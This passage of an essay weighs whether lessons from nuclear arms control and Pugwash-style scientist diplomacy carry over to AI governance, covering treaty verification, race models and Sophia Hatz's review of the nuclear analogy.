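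A treaty between states can bind private companies if the states are willing to enforce it at home. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass laws that bind companies and people under its control, and international inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants. The chemical industry helped work out rules it could accept. But chemical inspectors look for particular substances, and most of the industry has no commercial reason to make nerve gas, whereas AI companies want to build the systems that an agreement would restrict. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whom the Arms Control Association cites, find that restraint is harder when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy.

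Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements, which capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors could count AI chips instead, since chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe comes from better software running on roughly the same chips. A cap on chips might slow the explosion by limiting the computing power available for experiments, but inspectors who counted every chip correctly could still miss it.

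The same article describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage to the winner, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one version, the leading country would prefer to pause, but the country behind would use the pause to catch up. According to the article, making chips harder to get does not solve this problem. The country behind stops racing only when it comes to believe a catastrophe would do it more harm.

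If the model is right, scientists could have influence by changing what a rival government believes about the danger, which is close to what American scientists tried to do in Moscow. But the model treats each country as one player. In the United States, several companies are also racing one another, so persuading the government would not be enough.

Researchers can also try to change company policy directly, which physicists had little need to do. In his November essay, Amodei said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He claims competitors then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, explaining their choice to competitors gives researchers some influence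 that doesn't depend on a treaty or government.

### Learning from the differences

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, defends the nuclear comparison while accepting most of these objections. Her paper *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early development of the bomb, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz agrees that AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways, including the role of private industry, the difficulty of monitoring software and the lack of a consensus about risk like the one that followed Hiroshima.

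She finds that the comparison can still be useful in three ways. First, it supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the theory of mutual assured destruction to suggest that rivals might hold back from seeking dominance through AI if each could sabotage the other's projects. Second, it provides warnings. The RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control because the plan seemed designed to preserve an American lead, and that AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage will look just as unfair to rivals. Third, because governments once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international body, people can propose something equally ambitious for AI without sounding absurd.

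Some lessons depend on the differences between nuclear technology and AI. A scholar who works out why an inspection system for uranium would fail for software learns something about software. This is a good reply to critics who dismiss any comparison between unlike technologies.

But Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. Her review can show what scholars have used the comparison for, but it was not designed to measure how often their lessons were right or whether a different comparison would have been more useful.

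The review also barely addresses whether researchers can influence governments. It mentions expert communities mainly as one of several possible aids when formal verification is too difficult. None of the three uses that Hatz identifies requires Pugwash to have changed anyone's policy. For example, the theory of crisis stability would be just as useful to AI strategists if Soviet leaders had signed the ABM Treaty purely to save money, and a failed plan can still expand the range of options people are willing to discuss.

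The claim that AI researchers can shape policy because nuclear scientists did needs more support, because it uses one case to predict another. It depends on the evidence that the nuclear scientists succeeded, and it assumes that whatever made them successful is also present in AI. Differences between the two cases count directly against it. If Soviet leaders listened partly because the Americans had nothing to sell, company scientists cannot expect the same hearing. Hatz also repeats a warning from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that the nuclear case is a single example with a possibly biased record, which is a bigger problem for a prediction than for a source of ideas.

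Hatz's defence therefore supports reading the history of Pugwash for ideas, including how to influence people. An AI researcher might learn from it to prepare a specific argument, take it to a rival's scientists early, and avoid patrons who want publicity. The differences suggest further tactics, such as putting pressure on companies as well as governments. These may be sensible, but researchers would have to look outside the history of Pugwash for evidence that they work.
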